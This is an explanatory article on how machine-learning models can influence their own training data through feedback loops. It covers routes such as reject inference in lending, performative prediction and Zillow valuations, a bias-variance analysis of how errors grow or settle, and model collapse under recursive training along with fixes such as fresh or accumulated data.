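# When can a model influence its own training data? Accuracy, bias and variance in feedback loops

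## What does it mean for a model to influence its own training data?

A machine-learning model is a program whose parameters a developer fits to past examples, its training data. A model influences its own training data when its outputs help determine the data on which developers later train it or its successor. For example, an online shop's recommender affects what customers buy, and the shop then trains next month's recommender on those purchases. If the changed data go on to affect later outputs, the process is a feedback loop. Many deployed systems influence their training data, although textbook theory assumes that a model's outputs don't affect the examples it learns from. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) lists product recommendation, price forecasting, healthcare decision support and predictive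 policing as settings for feedback loops. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) notes that they are less common in weather prediction.

Much of the worry about these loops is about errors. A wrong output gets into the data, the next model reproduces it, and the error enters the data again. A perfectly accurate model would have no errors to pass on, but whether it could still start a loop depends on what "accurate" and "feedback loop" mean, and on how outputs get into the data. A bank that predicts loan defaults can serve as an example.

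### One turn of a lender's loop

The bank begins with records of past loans. Each record holds inputs, such as income and credit score, and a label for whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The bank trains a model on these records to estimate the probability of default. For each new applicant, the model outputs a number, say 0.12, and a decision rule, often a threshold, turns that number into an approval, a refusal or a higher interest rate. Months later, when an approved borrower has repaid or defaulted, the bank adds the case to its records, retrains the model, and uses the new version to score the next applicants.

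*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) draws this sequence as a chain of blocks. The diagram separates a person's actual capacity to repay, which nobody observes, from the recorded inputs and outcome, which are imperfect proxies for it. The separation matters because a lender's decision can affect any one of these without affecting the others.

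In the lending example in *FairSense* (2025), a tool for studying fairness over long periods, the developer can choose to leave the model static or update it periodically. If the model is static, the bank's decisions can still change applicants' credit scores, and therefore later predictions, but they don't influence any training data because the model is not trained again.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a simplified version, which it calls the acceptance loop. In each of 500 rounds, a new batch of artificial applicants arrives from the same distribution. The lender accepts those whose predicted default probability is at or below a threshold, learns the outcomes of only those it accepts, and retrains the model on everyone accepted so far. In this simulation, nothing the lender does affects who applies or who repays, so the model can influence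 its data only by determining whose outcomes the lender sees.

### Four routes from outputs to data

A model influences its training data most directly when its outputs become labels or text in that data. For example, a bank has no repayment records for applicants it rejected, so some lenders fill the gap with the model's own predictions, a practice known as reject inference. In its crudest form, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses a score cutoff to label each rejected applicant "good" or "bad", and retrains on both groups. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that the model's predictions for rejected applicants can be overconfident because these applicants differ from the accepted ones, and that repeated labelling carries the mistakes forward.

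They tried this on data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, and measured the share of bad loans among the applicants each model would accept. Ignoring rejected applicants gave 23.9 per cent, and the crude cutoff gave a slightly worse 24.6 per cent. A more cautious procedure gave 22.1 per cent. It discards the rejected applicants least like the accepted ones, then uses a simpler model to label only the cases it is confident about. So training on a model's own outputs can make the next model better or worse. The same can happen with images and text. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) uses "data feedback" to mean past model outputs influencing future training data, for example by replacing human annotations on the internet.

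A model's outputs can also affect which cases anyone observes. Of the 39,579 applicants whom Monedo accepted in the ordinary way, 39 per cent were bad risks. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused, and 66 per cent of those were bad. A better model would widen this gap, because it would keep out more bad risks. A dataset of accepted borrowers therefore describes a different population from the full set of applicants. In the simulation, a lender who tested its model on accepted borrowers would have expected about 1.4 per cent of loans to be bad, but the figure on a representative sample was about 21 per cent.

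A model can also change the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The rate makes the loan harder to repay and may cause the default. If it does, the bank retrains its model on a default that its own prediction helped cause. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts.

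Finally, outputs can change who uses the system. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech-recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using the product, so the company receives recordings only from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. In lending, the interest rate offered can also affect who applies. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Interest Rates and Consumer Credit in South Africa* reports that clients randomly offered higher-than-standard rates were 36 per cent less likely to apply than clients offered lower rates. Higher rates also reduced repayment.

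Lending records can show more defaults at higher interest rates either because different people borrow or because borrowers behave differently. Stiglitz and Weiss's *Macro-economic Equilibrium and Credit Rationing* explains both effects in theory: a higher rate raises the proportion of high-risk borrowers and gives each borrower a reason to take more risk. Karlan and Zinman's *Observing Unobservables* (2007) separates the two effects with an experiment on 58,000 mailed loan offers from a large South African lender. Each letter offered a randomized interest rate, and borrowers who agreed to it then learned their contract rate, which was randomized separately. Comparing borrowers who accepted the same offer but paid different rates shows how the rate affects behavior, while comparing those who accepted different offers but paid the same rate shows how the offer affects who borrows. Because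 the rates were set at random rather than by a model, the experiment tests the causal links that a feedback loop would depend on, but not the retraining.

### The classification by Pagan and colleagues

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops into five types, according to which block of the pipeline the decision affects. They checked these types against 24 papers on fairness in automated decisions. The four routes correspond to these types as follows.

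| Route | Example in lending | Type in Pagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs become labels or text | The lender enters predicted defaults as if they were observed | No separate type; nearest is the ML model loop |
| Outputs decide which cases are observed | The lender sees repayment only on approved loans | ML model loop |
| Outputs change the outcome | A higher rate makes default more likely | Outcome loop, or individual loop if the person's underlying capacity to repay changes |
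| Outputs change who uses the system | Members of a group with many refusals stop applying | Sampling loop |

The paper's definition of the machine learning (ML) model loop covers any decision that modifies the training or validation data, so it includes labels that the model itself supplies. But in all the paper's examples, the decision determines whether a case enters the data, as when a lender records only the loans it approved. If cases enter the data whatever the decision, the paper counts the result as a system with a growing memory and not as an ML model loop. That test gives the wrong answer for a lender that fills in rejected applicants' outcomes with its model's guesses, because every applicant enters the data but the model still supplies some of the labels. This is a good reason to treat labelling as a separate route.

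The table has no row for their remaining type, the feature loop, in which the decision changes the recorded inputs. A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score, one who defaults gets a lower score, and the bank sees the new score at the next application. Of the four routes, the feature loop is closest to the change in outcome, because in both cases the same person leaves a different record than they otherwise would have. Applicants can also drive this loop deliberately, for instance by opening several credit lines to improve their score without becoming better able to repay.

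One lender can have all five loops at once. Pagan and colleagues also require an outcome loop to close, so an interest rate that causes defaults forms a loop only if the bank later uses those defaults, for example in retraining.

### Bias, variance and noise

Accuracy needs as much care as the routes do, because a prediction can miss for three unrelated reasons. Guestrin (2022), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, separates them with a thought experiment. Suppose the bank could draw many training samples of the same size and train one model on each. For applicants with given inputs, let f be the true value, f̂ the prediction of one of these models, and f̄ the average prediction over all of them. Let y be the outcome that the bank eventually observes. Then

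expected squared error = E[(y − f̂)²] = σ² + (f − f̄)² + E[(f̂ − f̄)²].

The term σ² is noise, the randomness in the outcome that no model can predict from the inputs. The gap between f and f̄ is bias, or systematic error, which the formula squares. The last term is variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one random training sample to another. The formula comes from writing the error y − f̂ as (y − f) + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂), squaring it and averaging. The cross terms average to zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the training sample, and because f̄ is by definition the average of f̂.

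Suppose 20 per cent of applicants of one type default. Five models, each trained on a different sample, predict default probabilities of 0.21, 0.23, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.29 for these applicants. The average prediction is 0.25, which is 0.05 too high, so the squared bias is 0.0025. The predictions differ from their average by 0.04, 0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, so the variance is 0.0008. If a default is coded as 1 and a repayment as 0, the noise is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The expected squared error is the sum of these three terms, 0.1633, and nearly all of it is noise.

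A model that always put the probability at exactly 0.20 would have no bias and no variance, but its expected squared error would still be 0.16. In the claim about feedback loops, "perfectly accurate" means having no bias and no variance. This is a weaker standard than the ideal in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), which describes a predictor that gets every individual's outcome right and calls it impossible in practice.

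These literatures also use "bias" in other senses. Kozodoi and colleagues use "sampling bias" to mean that the training sample differs from the population. *Closing the Loop*, a short companion to the classification paper, links sampling and ML model loops to representation bias, individual loops to "life bias" (disadvantages that past decisions have built into people's lives), and feature and outcome loops to measurement bias. These are faults in the data or in society, and they need not produce bias in the statistical sense. For example, Kozodoi and colleagues note that if a lender accepts people based only on their recorded inputs, a method such as logistic regression may need no correction for the rejected applicants missing from the training data.

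### Three meanings of "feedback loop"

In the weakest sense, a model influences its own training data whenever its outputs causally affect the data it is later trained on. Pagan and colleagues come close to this usage when they call a system closed-loop if its decision feeds back into one of its parts, regardless of the consequences. Veprikov and colleagues define repeated learning just as broadly, as learning in which the input data may depend in part on the system's earlier predictions.

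A stricter sense requires the path to change the data from what the bank would have collected if the outputs had not reached the data. Under Veprikov and colleagues' mathematics, a path can exist without causing a lasting change. They treat each round of training and use as a mapping from one probability distribution to the next, and they follow the residuals, the gaps between recorded outcomes and predictions. In the family of cases they work with, a single scale factor governs the residuals. If it grows without limit, the residuals shrink to nothing. They call this a positive feedback loop and expect it where people rely heavily on the predictions and follow them closely. If the factor falls to zero, the residuals spread without limit, which they call error amplification. If it settles at a positive constant, the distribution stops changing, even though the system is still retraining on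 data that its predictions have reached.

The most demanding sense of influence requires the change to grow from round to round. Engineers call a loop that amplifies its input positive and one that damps it negative, while other writers use "negative" for loops with bad results. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system settles down, and where. They simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group fell from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stayed there. In another run, the recommender began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new click data reduced that error to about zero. In a third, a recommendation made a click more likely and the lack of one made it less likely. The model started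 out unbiased and ended about 0.2 away from users' real interest, too high for one group and too low for the other. Pagan and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration, so these runs show that a loop's effect can grow, shrink or level off, but not how often each happens.

An accurate model can have a causal path to its own training data. If the bank had exact default probabilities, it would still refuse some people, set rates for others and build its next dataset from the loans it made. The claim about perfect accuracy must therefore refer to the two stronger senses of influence, changed data and growing change.

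The idea that an accurate model leaves its training data unchanged is most plausible where the model's outputs become labels. If 20 per cent of some type of loan applicant would default, and a bank fills in missing records by drawing defaults at exactly that rate, the invented records have the same statistics as real ones. A model that put the rate at 25 per cent would distort the data, and whether the distortion grows depends on the gain, the factor by which an error in one version of a model reappears in the next. Where the bank learns only from loans it approved, even exact probabilities change the mix of cases, because risky applicants drop out of the records, although the default rate among people with identical inputs can stay accurate. Where the interest rate itself causes defaults, the default rate an accurate model must match depends on what the bank does with the prediction.

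## Why would a perfectly accurate model start no feedback loop?

Suppose, as before, that the bank fills in missing repayment records by drawing defaults at exactly the true rates, so the invented records have the same statistics as real ones. If the bank trains its next model on real and invented records together, the combined data has those statistics too, and the next model learns the same default rates as the last. Records drawn from the new model then have the same statistics as before, so later rounds of training don't change the rates.

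Let P be the distribution of outcomes that the world would supply for given inputs, M the distribution of the model's outputs, and s the share of records that the model writes. The training data then follow the mixture (1 − s)P + sM. If M = P, the mixture equals P for any value of s, even if the model writes every record. A training procedure that recovers the distribution of its data will return P, which is the model the bank started with. P is therefore a fixed point, meaning that neither the model nor the distribution of its data changes when the bank deploys the model and retrains it.

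*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for generative models, which produce new data, such as images, that resemble their training data. Each model in the paper trains on a mix of real data and samples from its predecessor. With an unlimited supply of both, the best model in its family is a fixed point for any mix that includes real data. This is because training picks the parameters that make the data most probable. The best model's parameters do this for the real data by definition, and for the model's own samples because no other distribution gives those samples a higher average log-probability. They are therefore the best fit to the mix as well.

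This best model need not be perfect. Suppose a developer fits a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, to people's incomes, which are lopsided. The best-fitting curve has the right mean and variance but the wrong shape. Adding samples from it makes the data more symmetric but doesn't change their mean or variance, so refitting gives the same curve. In this setting, perfect accuracy is enough to prevent a feedback loop, but it isn't always necessary.

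### How an error passes from one model to the next

A simple equation, meant only as an illustration, shows what happens when the match is inexact. Let e be the model's error, for example the number of percentage points by which it overstates the default rate. Then

next e = g × current e + b + u.

Here g is the gain, b is the bias that each round adds, and u is a random error with mean zero and variance v, independent across rounds. If the model writes half of the records and is 5 points too high, and the other half are fresh and correct, the mixed data is 2.5 points too high. The gain is then 0.5, the share of records that the model writes.

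If the current error, b and v are all zero, the next error is zero, and so is every error after it. The claim about perfect accuracy therefore requires both a perfect first model and a training procedure that adds no error in any later round. Bertrand and colleagues assume unlimited data for this reason, since a finite sample almost never has exactly the same proportions as the distribution it comes from.

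Applying the equation n times to a starting error e₀ gives an average error of

gⁿe₀ + b(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹).

If the gain is between 0 and 1, the starting error fades and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − g), so the average error settles at b/(1 − g). Each round also multiplies each existing random error by g, and therefore its variance by g². The variances of independent errors add, so the total variance approaches v(1 + g² + g⁴ + …) = v/(1 − g²).

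With a gain of 0.5, a bias of 1 point per round produces average errors of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 points in the first three rounds, and the error levels off at 2. With a gain of 0.9, the first three errors are only a little worse, at 1, 1.9 and 2.71 points, but the error levels off at 10. It takes 22 rounds to reach 9 points, so a developer who watched only the first few rounds would badly underestimate the final error.

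| Gain | What is left of a single 1-point error after 10 rounds | Long-run average error if each round adds a bias of 1 point | Long-run variance if each round adds a variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 1 | No limit: rises by 1 each round | No limit: rises by 1 each round |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | No limit: rises faster each round | No limit: rises faster each round |

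At a gain of exactly 1, the feedback loop does not correct the model's errors. If no new errors arrive, every value is a fixed point, whether it is right or wrong. A simulation by Veprikov and colleagues shows why agreement between a model and its data can then mislead. They fitted linear regressions to 2,000 artificial records and replaced the recorded outcomes, one at a time, with outcomes based on the model's predictions. When every replacement equalled the prediction exactly, the gap between records and predictions shrank towards zero. An inaccurate model could reach the same agreement without fresh data.

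At a gain above 1, the truth is still a fixed point, but any error moves the model further from it each round. With a gain of 1.1, an error of a hundredth of a point exceeds a full point after 49 rounds. A default rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the equation describes only the early part of this growth. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated such growth with intensive-care records. When clinicians adopted every label the model predicted, the rate of false positives kept climbing with each update. That pattern fits either a gain above 1 or a gain of 1 with some new bias at every update.

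Two systems can share a fixed point at the truth but respond very differently to a small error. Bertrand and colleagues therefore treat stability as a separate question, and prove that repeated retraining stays close to the best model if the first model is good enough and real data make up a large enough share of each training set. In their experiment with images of faces, a model trained only on its own output produced worse and worse pictures, while training on an equal mix of real and generated images kept the quality close to that achieved with real images alone.

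Whether a bias builds up also depends on whether each round adds it again to the model's own output. The bell curve's misfit doesn't build up, because its samples already have the shape of a bell curve and refitting them adds no further distortion. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses a bias that is added every round. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In this analysis, the removal stops slightly early, so each image keeps a trace of noise. Even if every model learns its training data without error, the next model trains partly on these noisy images and adds its own trace of noise. With a constant share of fresh data, the models' output settles at a single limiting distribution. If nearly all the data are fresh, only one round's worth of noise remains. As the fresh share approaches zero, the noise builds up until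 nothing else is left. The formula b/(1 − g) behaves similarly, staying close to b when the gain is small and growing without limit as the gain approaches 1.

The formula for variance assumes that random errors are independent, which may not be true in real systems. Language models choose words partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. *Break Step* (2026) examines what happens when every request in every generation of models uses the same seed. Phrases that the seed happens to make more likely then become more common with each generation, and the variety of words falls quickly. A random error that repeats exactly acts as a bias in the equation. At a gain of 0.9, it grows to ten times its original size, whereas independent errors would leave a typical error only 2.3 times that of a single round. According to *Break Step*, using a new seed for each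 generation slows the loop but doesn't remove the problem if all requests in a generation still share that seed.

### Estimating the gain for house prices

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, estimated something close to a gain for the Zestimate, the home valuation that the property website Zillow publishes. Buyers and sellers see the valuation before they agree on a price, and Zillow later trains its algorithm on the prices they agreed. Malik and Manzoor model the result as

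expected sale price = (1 − α) × true value + α × published valuation,

where α measures how far people rely on the valuation. They illustrate it with a painting worth $100 and a reliance of 0.5. If an algorithm values the painting at $100, people's average valuation stays at $100. If it says $110, the average moves to $105, and the sale price follows. Half of the error has then entered the next round's data. For an error that all comparable items share, reliance therefore plays the role of the gain. Errors that differ from one home to the next partly cancel when the algorithm averages over many sales.

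When Zillow updated its algorithm, it also revised past valuations. To measure reliance, the researchers used these revisions to identify homes that had gone on sale while their published valuation was probably too high or too low. After matching homes on features such as floor area and age, they compared a group with valuations averaging 7.1 per cent too high with a group averaging 7.1 per cent too low. Sale prices differed by 2.2 per cent, about 15 per cent of the difference in valuations. This share was about 10 per cent for large homes and about 50 per cent for small ones. These estimates depend on the revisions being unrelated to anything that buyers could see and the researchers could not.

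With a gain of 0.15, a bias that returned every round would settle at only about 1.2 times its original size, and even a gain of 0.5 would only double it. But the gain may rise, because people rely more on a valuation that looks accurate. Zillow judges accuracy by comparing its valuations with sale prices, which the valuations have already pulled towards themselves. In Malik and Manzoor's theory, this makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is, so people rely on it more, which makes it look more accurate still.

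In one worked example, buyers' and sellers' own valuations are typically off by $10,000. If the algorithm's measured error is $20,000, reliance on it starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.5. If the measured error is about $14,000, reliance rises to 1. The better algorithm adds smaller errors, but the market no longer corrects them. A perfect algorithm would still do no harm here, but a nearly perfect one might do more than a little. The Zillow data show that people rely on the valuations, but they don't show that this feedback loop occurs.

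True values also change over time. In Malik and Manzoor's model, buyers' tastes drift from one period to the next, so a valuation that is exactly right this year can be wrong next year. In the equation for e, a change in the true value has the same effect as a new error. With a low gain, new sales soon correct that error. If people relied completely on the published valuation, sale prices would stop reflecting the change in taste, and the algorithm would have no data about it.

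A developer can also measure feedback by adding a little random noise to each published prediction, as *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes. The noise is unrelated to events in the world, so if the next prediction rises and falls with it, feedback must be the cause. The slope of that relationship gives the strength of the feedback. The paper's method detects feedback through the inputs of a fixed model, but the same test across a retraining would estimate g. Malik and Manzoor consider a similar method for house prices and warn that public scrutiny might rule out deliberate errors in people's valuations.

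### The right distribution or the fewest mistakes

The fixed-point argument requires the model's outputs to have the right distribution, and the model that makes the fewest mistakes may not meet that condition. Suppose 60 per cent of cases are positive, the rest are negative, and nothing in the inputs tells them apart. A model that always answers "positive" is right 60 per cent of the time, and no other rule does better, but all its labels are positive. A model that answers "positive" at random 60 per cent of the time is right in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of cases, yet its labels preserve the original proportions. *Data Feedback Loops* makes the same point with indistinguishable photographs of nurses and doctors.

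A developer has 1,000 real records, 600 of them positive, and adds 1,000 labels from the always-positive model. The dataset now has 1,600 positives among 2,000 records, or 80 per cent. Another 1,000 labels raise the share to 87 per cent. If the developer tests the model on this dataset, its accuracy seems to have risen from 60 to 87 per cent, because the model's own answers make up a growing share of the test. With the random labels, the share of positives stays near 60 per cent and the measured accuracy near 52 per cent.

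Both ways of answering could use the same model, which puts the probability at exactly 0.6 and has no bias or variance in the sense of the squared-error formula. The damage comes from the rule that turns the probability into a label. A bank might know that certain applicants have a 20 per cent chance of default and still record each of them as "repaid", because 20 is less than 50. Its invented records for these applicants would then contain no defaults. Such a rule adds a large bias in every round, even when the probabilities are accurate. Fresh data limit the effect. In the 60/40 example, if people supply half of all new records and the always-positive model supplies the rest, the positive share levels off at 80 per cent.

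A model's outputs also have to match the true frequencies for each kind of input, not just the overall rate. If two equally large groups of cases are 90 and 30 per cent positive, the overall rate is 60 per cent. A model that answers "positive" 60 per cent of the time in both groups matches that rate, but if its labels made up half of the data, the recorded rates for the groups would be 75 and 45 per cent. Matching the true frequencies conflicts with minimising the number of mistakes unless the inputs fully determine the outcome, in which case a model that always gives the right answer also has the right distribution.

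### What else the argument assumes

The argument so far depends on every case entering the data, whatever the model outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* makes a similar assumption by keeping the mix of inputs fixed. This assumption is reasonable for photo-tagging software, which is unlikely to change what people photograph, but not for a bank that learns about repayment only from the loans it approves.

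The argument also assumes that P doesn't depend on the model. In performative prediction it does, so there may be no single distribution for all models to match. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) simulates a predictor that runs for 52 weeks between trainings. Its coefficients start exactly right, but each prediction shifts the inputs to later predictions. Without a correction, the predictions settle at a constant error.

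Retraining does not always remove such an error. Baumann also describes the simulation in which recommendations made clicks more likely. The retrained model in that simulation predicted clicks well but estimated people's underlying interest poorly. It counts as accurate if its target is the clicks people make when they see recommendations, but not if its target is the clicks they would have made without them.

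## Can random error alone make a model drift?

A model can drift from the truth even if it has no bias. When a model writes all of its successor's training data, the gain is 1, so nothing corrects the small sampling error that each round adds. These errors build up even if the first model is perfect.

### Estimating a coin from its own tosses

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, gets 53 heads and estimates the probability of heads at 0.53. A computer then simulates 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.53, and the share of heads becomes the new estimate. Each later round repeats this with the latest estimate. The method has no bias, because each new estimate equals the previous one on average, so the expected estimate stays at 0.53.

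Individual runs do move. If the current estimate is p, the next has a variance of p(1 − p)/100, so an estimate near one half typically shifts by 5 percentage points a round. Later rounds don't tend to correct the shift, because their tosses follow the new estimate and not the real coin. Eventually, all 100 tosses in a round come up the same, and the estimate stays at 0 or 1 from then on.

We can track how fast this happens with p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero for one that always lands the same way. If q is the next estimate, the average of q(1 − q) is the average of q minus the average of q². The average of q is p, and the average of q² is p² plus the variance, p(1 − p)/100. The difference is 0.99 × p(1 − p), so the expected value falls by 1 per cent each round and halves in about 69 rounds. For a fair coin, it is about 0.00001 after 1,000 rounds. In a run that hasn't finished,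 p lies between 0.01 and 0.99, so p(1 − p) is at least 0.0099. The chance that a run is still going after 1,000 rounds is therefore less than 1 in 900.

Because the expected estimate never changes, the share of runs that end at all heads must equal the coin's true probability of heads. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, plotted 25 runs that started from a coin with a 20 per cent chance of heads, and the estimate tended to 0 or 1 in every run. Over many runs, about 80 per cent would end at 0 and 20 per cent at 1. The final estimates would still average about 20 per cent, although none of them would be close to it.

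A word can disappear in the same way. If a program generates each new text by sampling words at their frequencies in the previous one, a word that is missing from one text never returns. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word with λ occurrences in the first text survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). A word that occurs once has about a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the next round, while one that occurs 100 times has at least a 63 per cent chance of lasting 100 rounds. A huge dataset therefore makes common words likely to last many rounds but does little for the rarest.

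### Refitting a normal distribution to its own samples

In the second example, each round draws 100 values from a normal distribution and fits a new normal distribution to them. The new mean is the average of the 100 values. The new variance is the sum of the squared distances from that average, divided by 99 to make the estimate unbiased. Dividing by 100 would make it 1 per cent too low on average, because the values lie closer to their own average than to the true mean.

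With the unbiased estimate, the expected variance never changes, but a typical run has lost most of its variance after 100 rounds. An estimate from 100 values is typically off by about 14 per cent, and these errors multiply from round to round. A rise of 14 per cent followed by a fall of 14 per cent leaves 1.14 × 0.86, or 98 per cent of the original variance. After 100 rounds, or 50 such pairs, about 36 per cent remains (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

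A more exact calculation gives a similar result. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, the sum of 99 squared standard normal numbers divided by 99. The factor averages 1, but its natural logarithm averages −0.01014. Over 100 rounds the logarithms add up to about −1.014 on average, so a typical run keeps about e^−1.014, or 36 per cent, of its variance. About three-quarters of runs lose variance overall. The expected variance stays constant because about one run in six ends with more than 1.5 times its original variance, and a few of these end with far more.

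The maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the curve that makes the 100 values most probable, divides by 100 and so multiplies every estimate by a further 0.99. Over 100 rounds, this bias alone would leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the expected variance. Random error alone would leave a typical run with almost the same share, 36 per cent, so together they leave it with 0.37 × 0.36, or about 13 per cent.

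Larger samples reduce both kinds of damage. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds before the variance disappears is roughly proportional to the number of values per round. With a million values per round instead of 100, the losses in this example would take about a million rounds.

### Model collapse

Ensign described the coin result in a 2021 blog post, *Training models on their own outputs*, and tried the same loop on several kinds of model. One was a linear classifier, which separates points on a plane with a straight line. Ensign used a randomly chosen line to label some points, trained a classifier on them, used that classifier to label new points, and trained the next classifier on those. The angle between the original line and the learned one followed a random walk, with small steps when each round had 1,000 points and much larger steps when it had 10. The labels contained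 no noise, so the errors arose because a limited number of points doesn't determine the line exactly.

Ensign also used Shakespeare to train a word-pair model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it. After 10,000 rounds of training on its own output, the model had converged to fixed lines such as "Please you see then?" This happens because, as with the coin, the shares of the words that could follow a given word vary randomly until only one word is left.

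GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, behaved less predictably. Ensign repeatedly fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 4,000 tokens, or word pieces, of its own text. Runs tended towards endless repetition or near-random text, depending partly on a setting called temperature. Temperatures below 1 make likely words even more likely, and temperatures above 1 make unlikely words more likely. Both add a bias, so only the runs at exactly 1 show the effect of random error alone. Those runs also tended to lose variety, but Ensign had too few runs to draw firm conclusions.

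Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, and their 2024 paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made it the standard name for this process. They define it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Models lose rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They treat finite samples as the main cause. They also name two causes that mostly produce bias: models that can't represent the true distribution, and flaws in the training procedure.

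Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, then gave it each block of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64. These continuations became the next model's training data. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later models were trained on none of the original text, they lost performance, reported as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each round included a random 10 per cent of the original data, the loss was minor. In one example, a ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

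The experiment shows that a feedback loop can degrade a language model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of random error. The models generated text with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one. Beam search consistently leaves out less likely wording, so it adds a bias, much like the rule that labelled every case "positive". The results of Suresh and colleagues also suggest that sampling error alone would remove only rare words in nine rounds.

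Researchers also disagree about whether this was a collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. By their reading, perplexity in the 2023 preprint rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. They argue that the models had not collapsed under definitions that require error to grow without limit or rare data to disappear. The models had collapsed under another definition, because later models wrote text that the first model would never have produced.

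The normal distribution shows why the definitions matter. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the fitted variance falls to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance between the fitted and original distributions grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the variance shrinks. But Suresh and colleagues show that the mean eventually settles in any single run, because its steps shrink along with the variance. The average distance keeps growing only because the mean drifts very far in a few runs.

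### A constant share of fresh data

If some of the 100 tosses in each round come from the real coin, the gain g falls below 1 and the drift stops. With 10 real tosses, for example, g is 0.9. For a fair coin, each round adds a variance of 0.0025 and keeps about 0.99g² of the existing variance, so the total variance settles near 0.0025/(1 − 0.99g²). The square root of this total is the typical long-run error.

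| Real tosses in each round of 100 | Gain | Typical long-run error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 |

When half of the tosses are real, the estimate is almost as good as when all of them are. One real toss in 100 stops the estimate from staying at 0 or 1 for ever, but leaves it very poor. The number of real tosses matters too. With 10,000 tosses a round, 1 per cent of them real, the typical error would be only about 3.5 points. In Ensign's classifier experiments, 1 per cent of true data was enough to keep the random walk from going too far.

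Fresh data don't remove all the error in this setting because each round discards the previous round's tosses, so the estimate can never be better than one from 100 real tosses.

### Keeping all earlier data

Another way to stop the drift is to discard nothing. Suppose each round adds 100 simulated tosses to all the earlier ones, including the 100 real tosses at the start. The gain is still 1, since the new tosses agree on average with the current estimate. But in round i the new batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its random error moves the estimate only 1/i as far and adds only 1/i² as much variance. The total variance is at most

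1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645

times the variance of the first estimate. A typical error of 5 points can therefore grow to about 6.4 points, however many rounds follow. Ensign had seen the same shrinking steps when the classifier's dataset was allowed to grow.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved this limit for linear regression and tested the idea on larger models. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They then had it write a new dataset of the same size and trained a new model from scratch. The first model's loss on held-out stories was 1.82 (lower is better).

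| Training data for each new model | Error in linear regression after 10 rounds, as a multiple of the first | After 100 rounds | Loss of the fourth GPT-2 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output, same amount each round | 10 | 100 | 2.39 |
| Only the latest model's output, but more each round | 2.9 | 5.2 | 2.18 |
| Original data and all models' output | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.74 |

The middle row shows that larger datasets account for only part of the benefit of keeping old data. If the amount of synthetic data grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the regression error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, slightly faster growth keeps the accumulated error bounded.

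Keeping old data also worked for Llama 2 models with up to 126 million parameters and for a diffusion model that generates the shapes of molecules. It worked less well for a variational autoencoder, a type of model that compresses and reconstructs images, trained on photographs of faces. The autoencoder's error kept rising, although much more slowly than without the old data, and details such as glasses became rare in its output.

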